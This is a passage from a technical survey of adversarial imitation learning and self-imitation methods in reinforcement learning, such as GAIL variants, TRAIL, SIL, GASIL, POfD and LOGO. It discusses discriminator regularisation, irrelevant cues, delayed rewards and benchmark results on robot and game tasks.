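where k is the desired steepness, often 1. In the button example, the discriminator can no longer jump from certainty to certainty within a centimetre. Its score has to fall gradually with distance, so moving the hand from 50 to 10 centimetres earns a higher reward.

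Blondé and colleagues argue that methods that reuse old experience need a limit on the discriminator's steepness. In their experiments, discriminators without one gave the worst results. They also proved that sharp changes in the reward can build up over time into much larger changes in the agent's value estimates. Orsini and colleagues, however, got excellent results on the four easiest control tasks with no explicit regularisation. They also found that standard regularisation techniques nearly match the specialised ones. Blondé and colleagues reply in a later version of their paper that dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) also limit steepness, but less directly.

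That reply is plausible, but it doesn't cover the runs without regularisation, which worked best when the discriminator's updates were 100 to 300 times smaller than the agent's. Such slow learning may have had a similar effect to regularisation, so the evidence is stronger for restraining the discriminator in some way than for any one method.

*Label smoothing* replaces the labels 1 and 0 with values such as 0.9 and 0.1. The best discriminator then outputs 0.1 for behaviour that only the agent shows and 0.9 for behaviour that only the expert shows, which keeps the log-odds between −2.2 and 2.2. *Reward clipping* caps the size of the reward. Both methods prevent extreme values, but a hand at 50 centimetres would still get the same score as one at 10 centimetres, so the agent still can't tell from the reward which way to move. In Orsini and colleagues' tests, clipping clearly helped only the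 exponential formula −h·eʰ.

Training the discriminator on replayed data from the agent's earlier attempts, as well as the latest ones, makes it less likely to overfit to one batch. Orsini and colleagues got the best results with the largest store of old attempts they tried. They also tried training the policy with behavioural cloning first, so that it started close to the expert, but this helped very little overall. The policy usually got worse again soon, because the discriminator and the value estimates still started from random settings.

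The reward formula that Chirra and colleagues found by automated search addresses a related problem. During training, most of their agents' steps had log-odds between −1 and 0, and values near −2 were typical of random behaviour. At −2, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.13, while the discovered formula gives 0.002. Agents trained with the discovered formula became more decisive, much like agents trained on the true reward. A second search found formulas of nearly the same shape, and a search on another game found the same formula among its top five.

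But the formula is nearly flat below −2, so it should help little when the agent is far from the expert. Because the formula is also never negative, survival bias may explain part of its lead over the log-odds formula on the video games, though not its lead over GAIL's formula.

Restraining the discriminator too much causes the opposite problem. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained an agent to play Klask, a table game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to hit a ball into a goal. They stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's samples exceeded 75%. Training looked healthy because the discriminator's overall accuracy was 55–60%, but the agent played poorly and hovered near the centre of the board.

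To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues changed only the distance between peg and ball. The score fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had picked up a sensible feature of expert play, but its output only ranged from 0.50 to 0.52. The agent also sent commands at full speed, five times the expert's limit, on 99.65% of steps, which should have made it very easy to tell apart from the expert. The discriminator's low accuracy is therefore probably due to the restrictions on it and not to good imitation. Sohm and colleagues caution that, because of the difference in speed, they cannot tell whether the narrow range of scores caused the poor play.

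### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator can use any difference to tell the agent's samples from the expert's, including the lighting or the colour of the robot. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why this gets worse as the agent improves. At first, clumsy movements are enough to identify the agent. Once it moves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain, and the agent often can't change these. If the expert's recordings are brighter, for example, no action will make the agent's images brighter, so good and bad behaviour both get low scores.

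Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. An agent with an ordinary discriminator could learn to lift a red block, but not when the scene also contained a blue and a green block that had no role in the task. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration and classified any other arrangement as the agent's.

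Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers started the agent's attempts from the same arrangements as the demonstrations, the agent did much better. They also recorded 25 demonstrations that were not in the discriminator's training data. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the demonstrations it was trained on but stayed below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified real expert behaviour as the agent's.

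General regularisation doesn't solve this, because the discriminator needs information about where the blocks are to reward lifting one. Limiting how steeply the discriminator's output can change with its input helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong regularisation can make things worse, since the irrelevant cue is often easier to learn.

A remedy called TRAIL uses the first ten frames of each attempt. Almost nothing related to the task has happened by then, so any difference between the expert's early frames and the agent's must be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its loss on them, which pushes it to unlearn whatever differences it was using. TRAIL also ends the agent's attempts once the discriminator's score has stayed high for ten steps. Otherwise the agent's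 data would fill up with successes, and the discriminator would have to use irrelevant differences to tell them from the expert's.

TRAIL reached expert level on all four main tasks, including stacking and inserting blocks. Ending attempts early without the early-frame check always did worse and failed completely on insertion. An agent trained on the true sparse reward, with the demonstrations mixed into its training data, solved only the lifting task. This is fairly direct evidence that a discriminator can help where rewards are rare, provided that it relies on features relevant to the task.

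With the extra blocks, TRAIL's score fell from about 180 out of 200 to about 10 when the researchers stopped randomly varying the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images. TRAIL also can't use the early frames to detect an irrelevant difference that appears only later in the attempt. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead uses demonstrations from several sources, since a cue that depends on one camera or one operator is unlikely to hold for all of them.

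Human demonstrators' quirks can also act as irrelevant cues. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators trained on human demonstrations needed more regularisation, smaller networks and slower learning than those trained on demonstrations from other agents. They take this as a sign that discriminators overfit to these quirks more easily.

### Accuracy and success

In *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the discriminator's accuracy was a poor guide to how well the whole system worked. The agent was a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and its task was to put an object on a plate. The reference was a fixed set of recordings from a stronger model, which succeeded in 93.8% of attempts. Before discriminator training, the agent succeeded in 26.2%.

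| Discriminator | Its accuracy | Size of policy updates (learning rate) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions as inputs, heavy training | 0.998 | at most 0.00001 | 25.4% |
| Lighter training, label smoothing | 0.7–0.8 | at most 0.00001 | about 26% |
| Joint positions only, log-odds reward, weight decay, replayed data | 0.78 | 0.000002 | 26.2% |
| As in the row above | not reported | 0.00005 | 68.8% |

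Neither the near-perfect discriminator nor the remedies for saturation helped. The large gain came when Zhu and Wang increased the size of the policy's updates. The agent had apparently been learning too slowly to benefit from any reward. However, they did not repeat the first two set-ups with larger updates, so we can't tell whether the changes to the discriminator also mattered. With random numbers as rewards, the success rate during training briefly reached 42%, so a temporary peak is weak evidence that a reward works.

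Using each batch of attempts for four rounds of updates instead of one, together with longer training, raised the success rate to 76.6%. A gradient penalty made little difference.

In these figures, an attempt counts as a success if the object was on the plate at any moment. In one recorded attempt, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up and took it away. Only 58.6% of the best agent's attempts ended with the object on the plate. The discriminator can't directly penalise taking the object away, because it receives only the arm's joint positions. Restricting its inputs this way removed many irrelevant cues, but also the object's position, which defines the task. The missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the stronger model's own success rate also drops from 93.8% to 77.3% on the stricter measure.

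## Imitating the agent's own best attempts

When no expert or stronger model can demonstrate the task, the agent's own best attempts can serve as the reference. Researchers call this *self-imitation*. The reference can improve along with the agent, so it doesn't limit the agent's performance the way a fixed set of recordings does.

### A reference that improves

Guo and colleagues add a buffer to the usual loop to store the trajectories with the highest discounted returns so far. After each batch of attempts, any new trajectory with a higher return than a stored one replaces it. The rest of the loop works as it does with expert data. They call the method generative adversarial self-imitation learning (GASIL). Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018), in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*, developed the same method independently.

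The corridor with a hundred-move limit shows how the reference improves. Random play reaches the goal fairly often there, and discounting ranks the successes by length. At γ = 0.9, a run of 30 moves has a return of 0.047 and a run of 20 moves has 0.135. Suppose the best runs so far take 30 moves each, with 14 forwards, 4 backwards and 12 into a wall. If we ignore differences between cells, the best discriminator gives these scores:

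| Move | Share of stored steps | Share of an untrained agent's steps | D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 47% | 25% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Backwards | 13% | 25% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Into a wall | 40% | 50% | 0.44 | −0.22 |

The agent earns more reward by moving forwards more often, so its runs get shorter. Matching the buffer exactly would only make it as good as the stored runs, but its policy is still partly random, so some runs turn out better than average. A lucky run of 20 moves replaces one of the 30-move runs, giving the discriminator a better reference. This can continue until the buffer holds only perfect ten-move runs.

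### Replaying good actions without a new reward

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, reuse good attempts without a discriminator. Their method (SIL) stores each step together with R, the discounted return that followed it, and trains the policy directly to repeat the action. The loss for a stored step is

−log π(a|s) × (R − V(s))₊

Here V(s) is the agent's current estimate of its return from state s, and the subscript + means that negative values count as 0. If the estimate is 0.05 and the stored run earned 0.135 from the same state, the step has a weight of 0.085. A step therefore affects training only while its stored return is higher than the agent's current estimate.

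This can be enough to make an agent repeat a rare success consistently. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must pick up a key to open a door. An ordinary policy-gradient agent often picked up the key by chance but did not learn to do so consistently. With SIL added, it quickly learned to get the key and then started reaching the door. It scored 2,500, while three methods that give the agent a bonus for exploring scored between 75 and 273. SIL improved the score in 35 of 49 Atari games.

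SIL creates no new reward, which limits it in two ways. Guo and colleagues point out that it amounts to behavioural cloning weighted by outcome, so, like cloning, it doesn't teach the agent how to recover from unfamiliar states. Gangwani and colleagues note that if the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, R gives little information about which steps led to it, so a wasted move in a good run can get about as much weight as a useful one.

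### Results with delayed rewards

Guo and colleagues first tested GASIL on a point that moves around a plane collecting objects. Blue objects are worth 5, green ones 10 and orange ones −5, and fast movement carries a small penalty. PPO quickly settled on collecting a single green object. PPO with the discriminator's reward added learned more slowly at first but eventually collected two green objects. Both agents had found similar good trajectories early on. Guo and colleagues suspect that PPO stopped exploring because orange objects lay near the green ones and each collision with one reduced the task reward. The discriminator's reward depended only on closeness to the stored trajectories, so it included no separate penalty for collisions.

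GASIL was then tested on simulated robot tasks changed so that the reward arrived as a lump sum every 20 steps. Over ten runs per task, it improved on PPO by a large margin in every task. With the normal reward at every step, it still helped in most tasks, but less. It also generally beat PPO combined with SIL and PPO combined with behavioural cloning of the stored trajectories.

Gangwani and colleagues delayed the reward further, giving the whole sum at the last step of each attempt. The table shows average scores after 5 million steps. The last column shows PPO's scores with the normal reward.

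| Task | PPO, late reward | SIL, late reward | Discriminator, late reward | PPO, reward at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 252 | 257 | 2,996 | 3,401 |
| Hopper | 354 | 563 | 2,618 | 2,252 |
| Humanoid | 532 | 530 | 3,602 | 4,149 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 173 | 68 |
| Half Cheetah | −1,572 | not reported | 3,686 | 2,422 |
| Reacher | −12 | not reported | −12 | −5 |

On most tasks, the discriminator made up for nearly all of the missing feedback, or more than all of it. The comparison with SIL probably favours SIL, because Gangwani and colleagues tuned SIL separately for each task but used the same settings for their own method on every task. Selecting good attempts is not enough by itself. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly keeps the best of many candidate policies and generates new ones near them, scored only 205 on Walker.

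GASIL and the method of Gangwani and colleagues both use GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), so survival bias may account for part of the gain on Walker, Hopper and Humanoid. It can't explain the result on Half Cheetah, where all attempts have the same length.

Altmann and colleagues designed DIRECT, the method behind the lava gridworld results, somewhat differently. Its buffer holds 2,048 steps, each with the return that followed it, and the discriminator receives this return as an input along with the state and action. The policy's reward is

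χD + (1 − χ)r

where r is the task reward and χ sets the mix. With the late reward they used χ = 1, so the policy received only the discriminator's output. With a reward at every step they used χ = 0.5.

With the extra input, the discriminator can identify a stored step by its high return alone, so its output partly reflects how well an attempt went, not just how closely it resembled the stored ones. Altmann and colleagues did not test the effect of this input separately.

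The paper's printed loss and its text also use opposite labels. According to the text, the discriminator should output 1 for stored steps, but maximising the printed loss would make it output 1 for the agent's current steps. Using the discriminator's output, D, as the reward would then push the agent away from its best attempts, so the experiments presumably used the labels in the text.

Altmann and colleagues trained each method with eight random seeds for up to a million steps. DIRECT was far ahead when the reward came late but learned more slowly than PPO when the reward came at every step. The researchers attribute this delay to the buffer, which has to fill with good attempts before the discriminator becomes useful. A map of the trained discriminator's rewards in the every-step setting shows that they guided the agent towards the target and fell to zero for moves beside the lava.

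Another test moved the lava so that it blocked the route the agents had learned. None of the trained agents found a way round at first. After further training with the late reward, only DIRECT and SIL learned to reach the target again, which suggests that storing rare successes helps agents relearn, with or without a discriminator.

### How many attempts to keep

A small buffer gives the discriminator few examples, and a large one contains worse examples. On a walking task, Guo and colleagues found that GASIL did poorly with a buffer of either 500 or 5,000 steps. The average return of the stored trajectories fell as the buffer grew. Training the discriminator too little or too much relative to the policy also hurt performance.

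Gangwani and colleagues found no such pattern when they varied the buffer from 1 to 50 trajectories, or up to 50,000 steps. On Humanoid the scores were 2,861 with 1 trajectory, 3,602 with 10, 2,667 with 25 and 4,159 with 50, all far above PPO's 532. The best size therefore seems to depend on the task and implementation, though some of the variation is probably chance because there were only five runs per setting.

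### When every attempt fails

In the ten-move corridor, every attempt before the first success scores 0, so the buffer fills with arbitrary failures. The stored and current attempts both come from random play, so an ideal discriminator with plenty of data would output about 0.5 for every input.

With a small buffer, the discriminator's reward can be slightly worse than no reward. Suppose the stored runs happen to contain few moves east in the first cell, where east is correct. The discriminator then rewards the other moves, and the agent's chance of going east might drop from 25% to 10%. Its chance of reaching the goal would then fall from about one in a million to one in 2.6 million.

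SIL has the same problem. Oh and colleagues' agent never scored a point in the Atari game Venture, so it had no good experience to repeat. An agent with an exploration bonus scored 1,400. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes self-imitation as a passive form of exploration because it only reinforces good outcomes the agent has already found.

Most of the successes described above avoid this problem because every attempt earned a graded score. In the lava gridworld, the buffer can rank even the failures from the first batch, and the grid is small enough that random play occasionally reaches the target. DIRECT's results are therefore stronger evidence that a discriminator helps assign credit for delayed rewards than that it helps an agent search without any reward feedback.

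Gangwani and colleagues ran a harder test by changing three robot tasks so that the reward for moving forward began only once the robot had passed a certain distance. In the Hopper version, random variation in single actions did not produce hopping, so the agent had no hopping to imitate. The buffer filled with attempts in which the robot stood still and collected the small bonus for not falling over. In the Half Cheetah version, it filled with attempts in which the robot shuffled back and forth.

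Self-imitation can work with an all-or-nothing reward if the agent sometimes succeeds by chance. Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal (2026), in *Match or Replay*, tested this in mazes where the goal, and sometimes the agent, started in a different place each time. They kept the ten best trajectories and, usually 30% of the time, trained PPO on one of these instead of on a new attempt. In the mazes, this beat plain PPO, SIL and the method of Gangwani and colleagues. In a set of three-dimensional arenas, plain PPO occasionally reached the goal but kept losing the behaviour, whereas replay preserved it. So once the agent has some successes, a discriminator isn't always the best way to use them. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that replaying old attempts as if the current policy had produced them introduces some bias, but training remained stable.

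The agent needs some other source of exploration to get its first success. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Self-imitation Learning* (Kang and Chen, 2020) combines GASIL with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Its agent alternates between exploring and imitating, because adding the two rewards could give it conflicting signals.

The exploration survey also describes changing the goal after an attempt. If an agent trained to reach whatever goal it is given aims for the tenth cell but ends in the sixth, it can store that attempt as a successful example of reaching the sixth. This requires a task in which many end states make sense as goals, so it suits reaching and navigation better than winning a board game.

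### Fixation on an early success

Finding a small reward can be worse for self-imitation than finding none. Suppose the ten-move corridor also has a side passage with a reward of 0.1, three moves from the start. Random play finds this reward at least once in 64 attempts on average, more than 16,000 times as often as it finds the goal. After about 640 attempts, a buffer of ten runs would be full of trips to the side passage. A run that reached the goal would outrank them all, but an agent that has learned to copy the stored runs rarely goes anywhere except the side passage.

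Gangwani and colleagues tested self-imitation in a maze with two reward zones. The nearer zone gave 1 point per step, and the other, behind a wall, gave 10. All eight agents that imitated their own best attempts got stuck at the nearer zone. Agents trained with PPO alone also got stuck there, so self-imitation didn't cause the problem, but it didn't solve it either.

Oh and colleagues found the same thing in a gridworld where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and collect a treasure within 50 steps. They placed two apples worth 1 point each near the start, and many agents learned to collect only the apples. Only an agent with both SIL and an exploration bonus consistently learned to collect everything. The bonus was β/√N(s), where β sets its size and N(s) is the number of visits to state s, so the bonus shrinks with each visit.

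Imitating less also helps. On the Atari game Star Gunner, an agent using SIL learned quickly at first but finished with 31,309 points, compared with 57,372 without SIL. Reducing self-imitation later in training fixed this. Chaudhary and colleagues got their best results with 10–30% imitation and did worse with more. The same concern arises when training language models to use tools. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) replays a model's good attempts but adds a penalty to stop the model's behaviour from losing variety too early.

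Gangwani and colleagues' own remedy was to train eight agents together. Each agent imitates its own best attempts and also gets a reward for visiting state-action pairs that the others seldom visit. This second reward uses the same kind of density ratio as a discriminator, but it increases when the agent behaves differently from the others. Its weight falls during training, so the agents explore more at first and less later. In the maze, several of the eight reached the better zone. On the three robot tasks with a distance threshold, the best agent in the group scored 769, 1,949 and 208, against −286, 1,477 and −4 for a method that rewards novelty without self-imitation.

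More variety in the buffer might help too, as Altmann and colleagues suggest, but it can make imitation harder. Guo and colleagues noticed that their buffers often mixed several styles of behaviour, because the stored runs came from policies at different stages of training. Their policy chose each action from a bell curve around a single average. If half the stored runs pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, such a policy may average the two and steer into the obstacle.

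### Lucky outcomes

In a random environment, an attempt can get a high return through luck rather than good decisions, so ranking attempts by return can select the wrong ones to imitate. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing. The second lever averages only 0.5, but all the highest returns come from it. The buffer fills with its wins, and the agent learns to pull it even though its average reward is half that of the first.

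Gangwani and colleagues describe a milder case, in which two levers give the same reward with slightly different probabilities. If these are 50% and 60%, and the agent tries both equally often, about 55% of the rewarded attempts come from the better lever. An agent that matches the buffer will then choose that lever only about 55% of the time. Training several diverse agents makes it more likely that one of them learns to prefer the better lever, but someone still has to identify that agent.

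Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method, GASIL, guarantees improvement only in environments without randomness. The theory behind SIL has the same restriction, because a return that the agent got by luck once may be more than any policy can earn on average. In practice, GASIL's lead over PPO grew when Guo and colleagues added random noise to a walking robot's observations. This is a fairly mild test, since the noise changes at every step, tends to average out over a long attempt, and doesn't produce lucky high returns that make a bad policy look good.

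### Learning from failures

When successes are rare, failures are plentiful. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, therefore reverse the method and reward the agent for differing from failed attempts. They collected attempts from a random policy and had people with a basic understanding of the task judge them. If D is the probability that a step came from these failures and not from the agent, the main part of the reward is

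r + λ log(1 − D)

where λ sets the weight and r is the task reward, which is absent at most steps. With λ = 1, the second term is −2.30 for a step with D = 0.9 and −0.11 for one with D = 0.1. Wu and Cao also add a bonus for actions that look better than the policy's average under this reward.

They compared the method with TRPO, PPO, GAIL and Kang and colleagues' method, which adds a discriminator reward from demonstrations to the task reward. Each score is an average of ten runs.

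| Task | TRPO | PPO | GAIL | Demonstrations plus task reward | Failures plus task reward (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 24 | 1,697 | 67 | 377 | 1,350 |
| Hopper | 18 | 2,413 | 3,571 | 3,378 | 3,488 |
| Humanoid | 6 | 559 | 652 | 3,018 | 5,595 |
| Walker2D | 14 | 3,123 | 3,039 | 3,366 | 4,944 |
| Humanoid Standup | 30 | 125,179 | 93,214 | 92,883 | 94,601 |
| Pendulum | −177 | −1,267 | −879 | −960 | −1,008 |

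Learning from failures gave the best score on Humanoid and Walker2D, but plain PPO or TRPO scored highest on three of the other four tasks. GAIL's score of 67 on Half Cheetah is surprisingly low, given that Ho and Ermon reached 4,516 with four demonstrations. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that failures can replace expert data. Wu and Cao note that people may disagree about what counts as a failure, that tired or inexperienced judges make the data worse, and that failures are less informative in simple tasks.

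A more basic limit is that almost every sequence of moves in the ten-move corridor fails, so an agent can avoid every recorded failure and still be far from the goal. Many failures also contain correct moves. If a random run goes east in the first cell and then gets lost, the discriminator may penalise the correct first move along with the rest.

Punishing failure doesn't solve this. In the corridor, a reward of −10 for every failed attempt would leave the failures tied, just as they were at 0. *PGPO* (2026) reports a related result for language-model agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulator. Giving failed attempts −10 instead of 0 was not enough for effective training, and the agents did better with a method that judged individual steps using the outcomes of other attempts that passed through the same state.

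Failed attempts are more useful alongside successful ones. *DenseReward* (2026) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress from video, using successes, failures and recoveries from mistakes. Removing the failures from the training data raised the model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131.

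## Adding the discriminator's reward to the task reward

The discriminator's reward can supplement the task reward instead of replacing it. The agent receives a weighted sum of the two at every step. While successes are rare, nearly all of the feedback comes from the discriminator. Once the agent succeeds more often, the task reward begins to separate better attempts from worse ones.

### Getting past the demonstrator

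An agent that imitates a demonstrator perfectly earns only the demonstrator's return. Suppose a demonstrator bumps into a wall four times and takes 14 moves to walk the corridor, within the time limit. At γ = 0.9 its return is 0.25, compared with 0.39 for a run without bumps. An agent that receives only the discriminator's reward learns to copy the bumps, just as it would copy a human demonstrator's pauses.

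The task reward favours the shorter run, but the agent can learn from that difference only after it has reached the goal often enough. The reference can bring the agent to that point. Further improvement then depends on how finely the task reward ranks attempts. If every success gave a reward of exactly 1 with no discounting, the task reward could raise the success rate from 60% to 100%, but a clumsy success would receive as much reward as an elegant one.

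### Policy Optimization with Demonstrations

Kang and colleagues built their method, POfD, on this idea. It maximises

J(π) − λ × D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_ref)

where J(π) is the expected return on the task reward and D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. With λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very large λ it is close to GAIL. A discriminator estimates the divergence from samples, and the reward for each step becomes

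r(s, a) − λ log(1 − D(s, a))

The combined reward is the task reward plus λ times GAIL's reward. With λ = 0.1, a step with D = 0.8 gets an extra 0.16 and a step with D = 0.1 gets an extra 0.01. Kang and colleagues label the agent's samples 1, so their added term is −λ log D.

The training loop has the same four steps as before, except that in the third step the algorithm adds the weighted score to the task reward before the policy update. Any policy-gradient method can do the update.

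Kang and colleagues made rewards sparse in four ways. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the final state, for each stretch of forward movement, for surviving a set time, or, with a double pendulum, for keeping the upper pole above a set height. Most tasks had a single imperfect demonstration, and each result covers five runs. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, the demonstration scored 1,701. An agent trained on the normal dense reward scored 6,717, and POfD, which had only the sparse reward and the demonstration, scored 7,687.

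POfD also performed much better than its single demonstration on Humanoid and on Mountain Car, where GAIL had only matched the demonstrator. Reacher's target moves between attempts, so one trajectory covers little of the task, and the researchers supplied 15 trajectories.

Survival bias may have helped on Walker2d and Humanoid, where an attempt ends when the robot falls, but it can't explain the result on Mountain Car, where it discourages finishing. The sparse reward on Walker2d is also fairly easy to learn from because the robot receives it repeatedly for moving forward. Once the robot can walk at all, walking further brings more reward.

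### What the theorem promises

Kang and colleagues also proved that the reference helps, assuming that early in training the demonstrator's actions have a higher average advantage than the agent's, by at least some margin m. An action's *advantage* is how much more the agent would earn by taking that action once and then following its current policy than by following that policy from the start. The theorem gives a lower limit on the return after a policy update. This is the usual limit for methods like TRPO, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the new policy and the demonstrator's, plus m / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.01 adds 1 to the limit.

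In a sparse task the margin can be tiny. In the ten-move corridor, a correct first move raises an untrained agent's chance of success only from about one in a million to four in a million, because the agent will play the other nine moves at random. The assumption holds, but it guarantees almost nothing. A simpler explanation for POfD's fast early learning in practice is that the discriminator rewards the correct first move immediately.

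The theorem applies to individual updates and does not guarantee anything about the final policy. Once the agent performs as well as the demonstrator, the margin disappears but the penalty for distance remains. With a fixed λ, the policy that maximises the sum need not be the best one for the task. *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gong, Feng and colleagues) reports a similar difficulty when reinforcement learning refines a policy first trained by imitation. Imperfect demonstrations bias the later learning, and a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point restricts improvement further.

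### Letting the reference fade

One remedy is to reduce the weight over time. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) did this without a discriminator, in block-stacking tasks for a robot arm. Its training objective included a term for copying demonstrated actions, and the effect of the demonstrations faded once the learned policy outperformed them.

Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards Using Guidance from Offline Demonstration*, separated the two influences altogether. Their method, LOGO, makes two updates per round:

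1. An ordinary TRPO update improves the policy on the task reward alone.
2. A guidance update moves the result towards the demonstrator, but no further than a limit δₖ, measured by KL divergence.

In LOGO, a discriminator supplies the direction of the second update, with log D as its reward. The size of each update doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so multiplying the task reward by ten wouldn't change the balance between the task reward and the discriminator's reward, as it would in POfD.

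The limit δₖ stays constant at first, usually for 50 rounds. It then shrinks by 5% or 10% whenever the latest average return is higher than the average of the previous ten rounds. At 5%, about 14 improvements halve the limit. The guidance stops fading if the agent stops improving, whereas under a fixed schedule it could keep fading.

Rengarajan and colleagues took their demonstrations from partly trained agents. In a second set of tests, they also removed some measurements from each demonstrated state.

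| Task | Task reward | Demonstrated steps | Demonstrator's average score | Measurements kept in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 per step beyond 2 units | 3,869 | 1,370 | 7 of 11 |
| Half Cheetah | 1 per step beyond 20 units | 5,000 | 2,658 | 14 of 17 |
| Walker2d | 1 per step beyond 2 units | 4,584 | 2,449 | 10 of 17 |
| Double pendulum | Only at the end | 183 | 341 | 7 of 11 |

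Over five runs per task, TRPO made little progress and GAIL at best matched the demonstrator. TRPO pretrained with behavioural cloning started well and then stalled. LOGO came close to an agent trained on the dense reward. POfD also got a good start from the demonstrations but finished below LOGO. Rengarajan and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations' influence throughout training. LOGO still did well with the incomplete demonstrations but took longer.

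A further test on Hopper supports fading. With no decay, LOGO ended near the demonstrator's level, even though it still made a task-reward update in every round. When decay was delayed for 500 or 1,000 rounds, performance started to rise as soon as decay began. Whether decay began after 1, 50 or 100 rounds made little difference, probably because the limit shrinks only when the agent is improving.

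POfD's weaker results are harder to interpret because Kang and colleagues reported that it beat dense-reward training on Walker2d. The demonstrations and reward rules differed between the two studies. Rengarajan and colleagues also set LOGO's initial limit separately for each task, and a better λ might have helped POfD as well. Wu and Cao's version of POfD also did poorly on Half Cheetah, which adds to the doubt.

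LOGO has theorems too. Early in training its limit resembles POfD's, with the same kind of assumption, that the demonstrator's actions are better than the agent's by a margin in every state. For later rounds, a second theorem drops the assumption and states that one round cannot lower the return by more than

(√(2δ) γε + 3R_max δₖ) / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the TRPO update, ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, and R_max is the largest reward. The bound is too loose to offer any practical protection. With Hopper's settings (γ = 0.99 and an initial δₖ of 0.01) and rewards of at most 1, the guidance term alone allows the discounted return to fall by 300, but that return can never exceed 100. (The published proof also uses δₖ as a limit on a different measure of distance, the total variation. The correct term has √(δₖ/2) in place of δₖ, which makes the bound even looser.)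 The theorem does show that any harm from the guidance vanishes as δₖ shrinks to zero.

The researchers then tested LOGO on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to reach a point up to about a metre away within 20 seconds, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator was a policy from a simulator without realistic physics. This policy followed waypoints poorly on the real robot. TRPO alone produced what looked like aimless circling, while LOGO followed the waypoints well.

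In a second task, an obstacle stood in the way, and a collision carried a 1-point penalty. The demonstrator had no distance sensor and had never encountered an obstacle, so it nearly always crashed. LOGO's agent, which did have the sensor, learned to go around it. A demonstrator that fails the task can therefore still be useful if it shows part of the solution and its influence fades. However, the method still required reward design, because the demonstrator had learned in a simple simulator from a dense reward that the researchers wrote by hand.

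### Replacing the reference

Another way to outperform a mediocre demonstrator is to improve the reference set during training. SAIL, the method Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*, starts with one or four imperfect trajectories. It adds each new trajectory whose return exceeds the lowest in the set, so the agent imitates a teacher at first and gradually shifts to self-imitation.

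The task reward is used only to choose what enters the reference, and the policy never receives it. The reward for each step is −log(1 − D), as in GAIL, but the discriminator compares the reference with all of the agent's past behaviour, not just its latest attempts. The reward is therefore highest for behaviour that is more common in the reference than in the agent's history. Zhu and colleagues argue that this encourages exploration because it steers the agent away from what it has already tried. Early on, half of the steps used to train the policy come from the reference, and this share falls to zero once the agent starts to produce better trajectories.

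Zhu and colleagues tested SAIL on Walker2d, Hopper, Half Cheetah and Swimmer, with the whole reward given at the end of each attempt. SAIL outperformed the demonstrator on all four tasks and did almost as well with one trajectory as with four. POfD did poorly. They say this is because a single delayed reward is too noisy for learning good value estimates.

The comparison with POfD also favours SAIL because SAIL reuses old experience and the paper's version of POfD doesn't. The paper's tests of SAIL's own components are better evidence. When new trajectories couldn't join the reference, the final performance stayed at the teacher's level. Comparing the reference with only the latest attempts made the agent take longer to pass the teacher.

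Like other forms of self-imitation, SAIL needs returns that rank attempts reliably. The demonstrations mainly solve the problem of getting a first success, because the reference contains useful behaviour from the start.

### Tying the learned reward to known rewards

The methods above leave the discriminator's reward unchanged and control its influence. Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, change the reward itself. They start from AIRL, whose discriminator has the form

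D = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

In AIRL, the discriminator's log-odds are f(s, a) − log π(a|s), and f serves as the learned reward. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that f agrees with the task reward. If the task reward r is known for the expert's steps, Hybrid-AIRL adds the average of (f − r)² over those steps to the discriminator's loss. A weight β balances the two terms, from 0 for ordinary AIRL to 1 for fitting only the known rewards.

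The method also adds a cloning term with weight α to the policy's loss, to push the policy towards the expert's actions. Cloning quickly makes the agent's actions resemble the expert's, which would soon leave the discriminator with few bad examples to learn from. The researchers therefore add random noise to the agent's actions before the discriminator receives them.

On Mountain Car, Silue and colleagues trained fresh agents on the finished reward function f. A β of about 0.25 worked best, and a β of 1 made the results worse, as one would expect in that task. The reward is −1 per step whatever the agent does, so an f fitted only to the expert's known rewards would be −1 everywhere in the data and give the agent no information about which way to push. The same problem arises in any task whose reward is 0 at nearly every step, because known rewards can correct a learned reward but can't supply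 detail that the task reward lacks.

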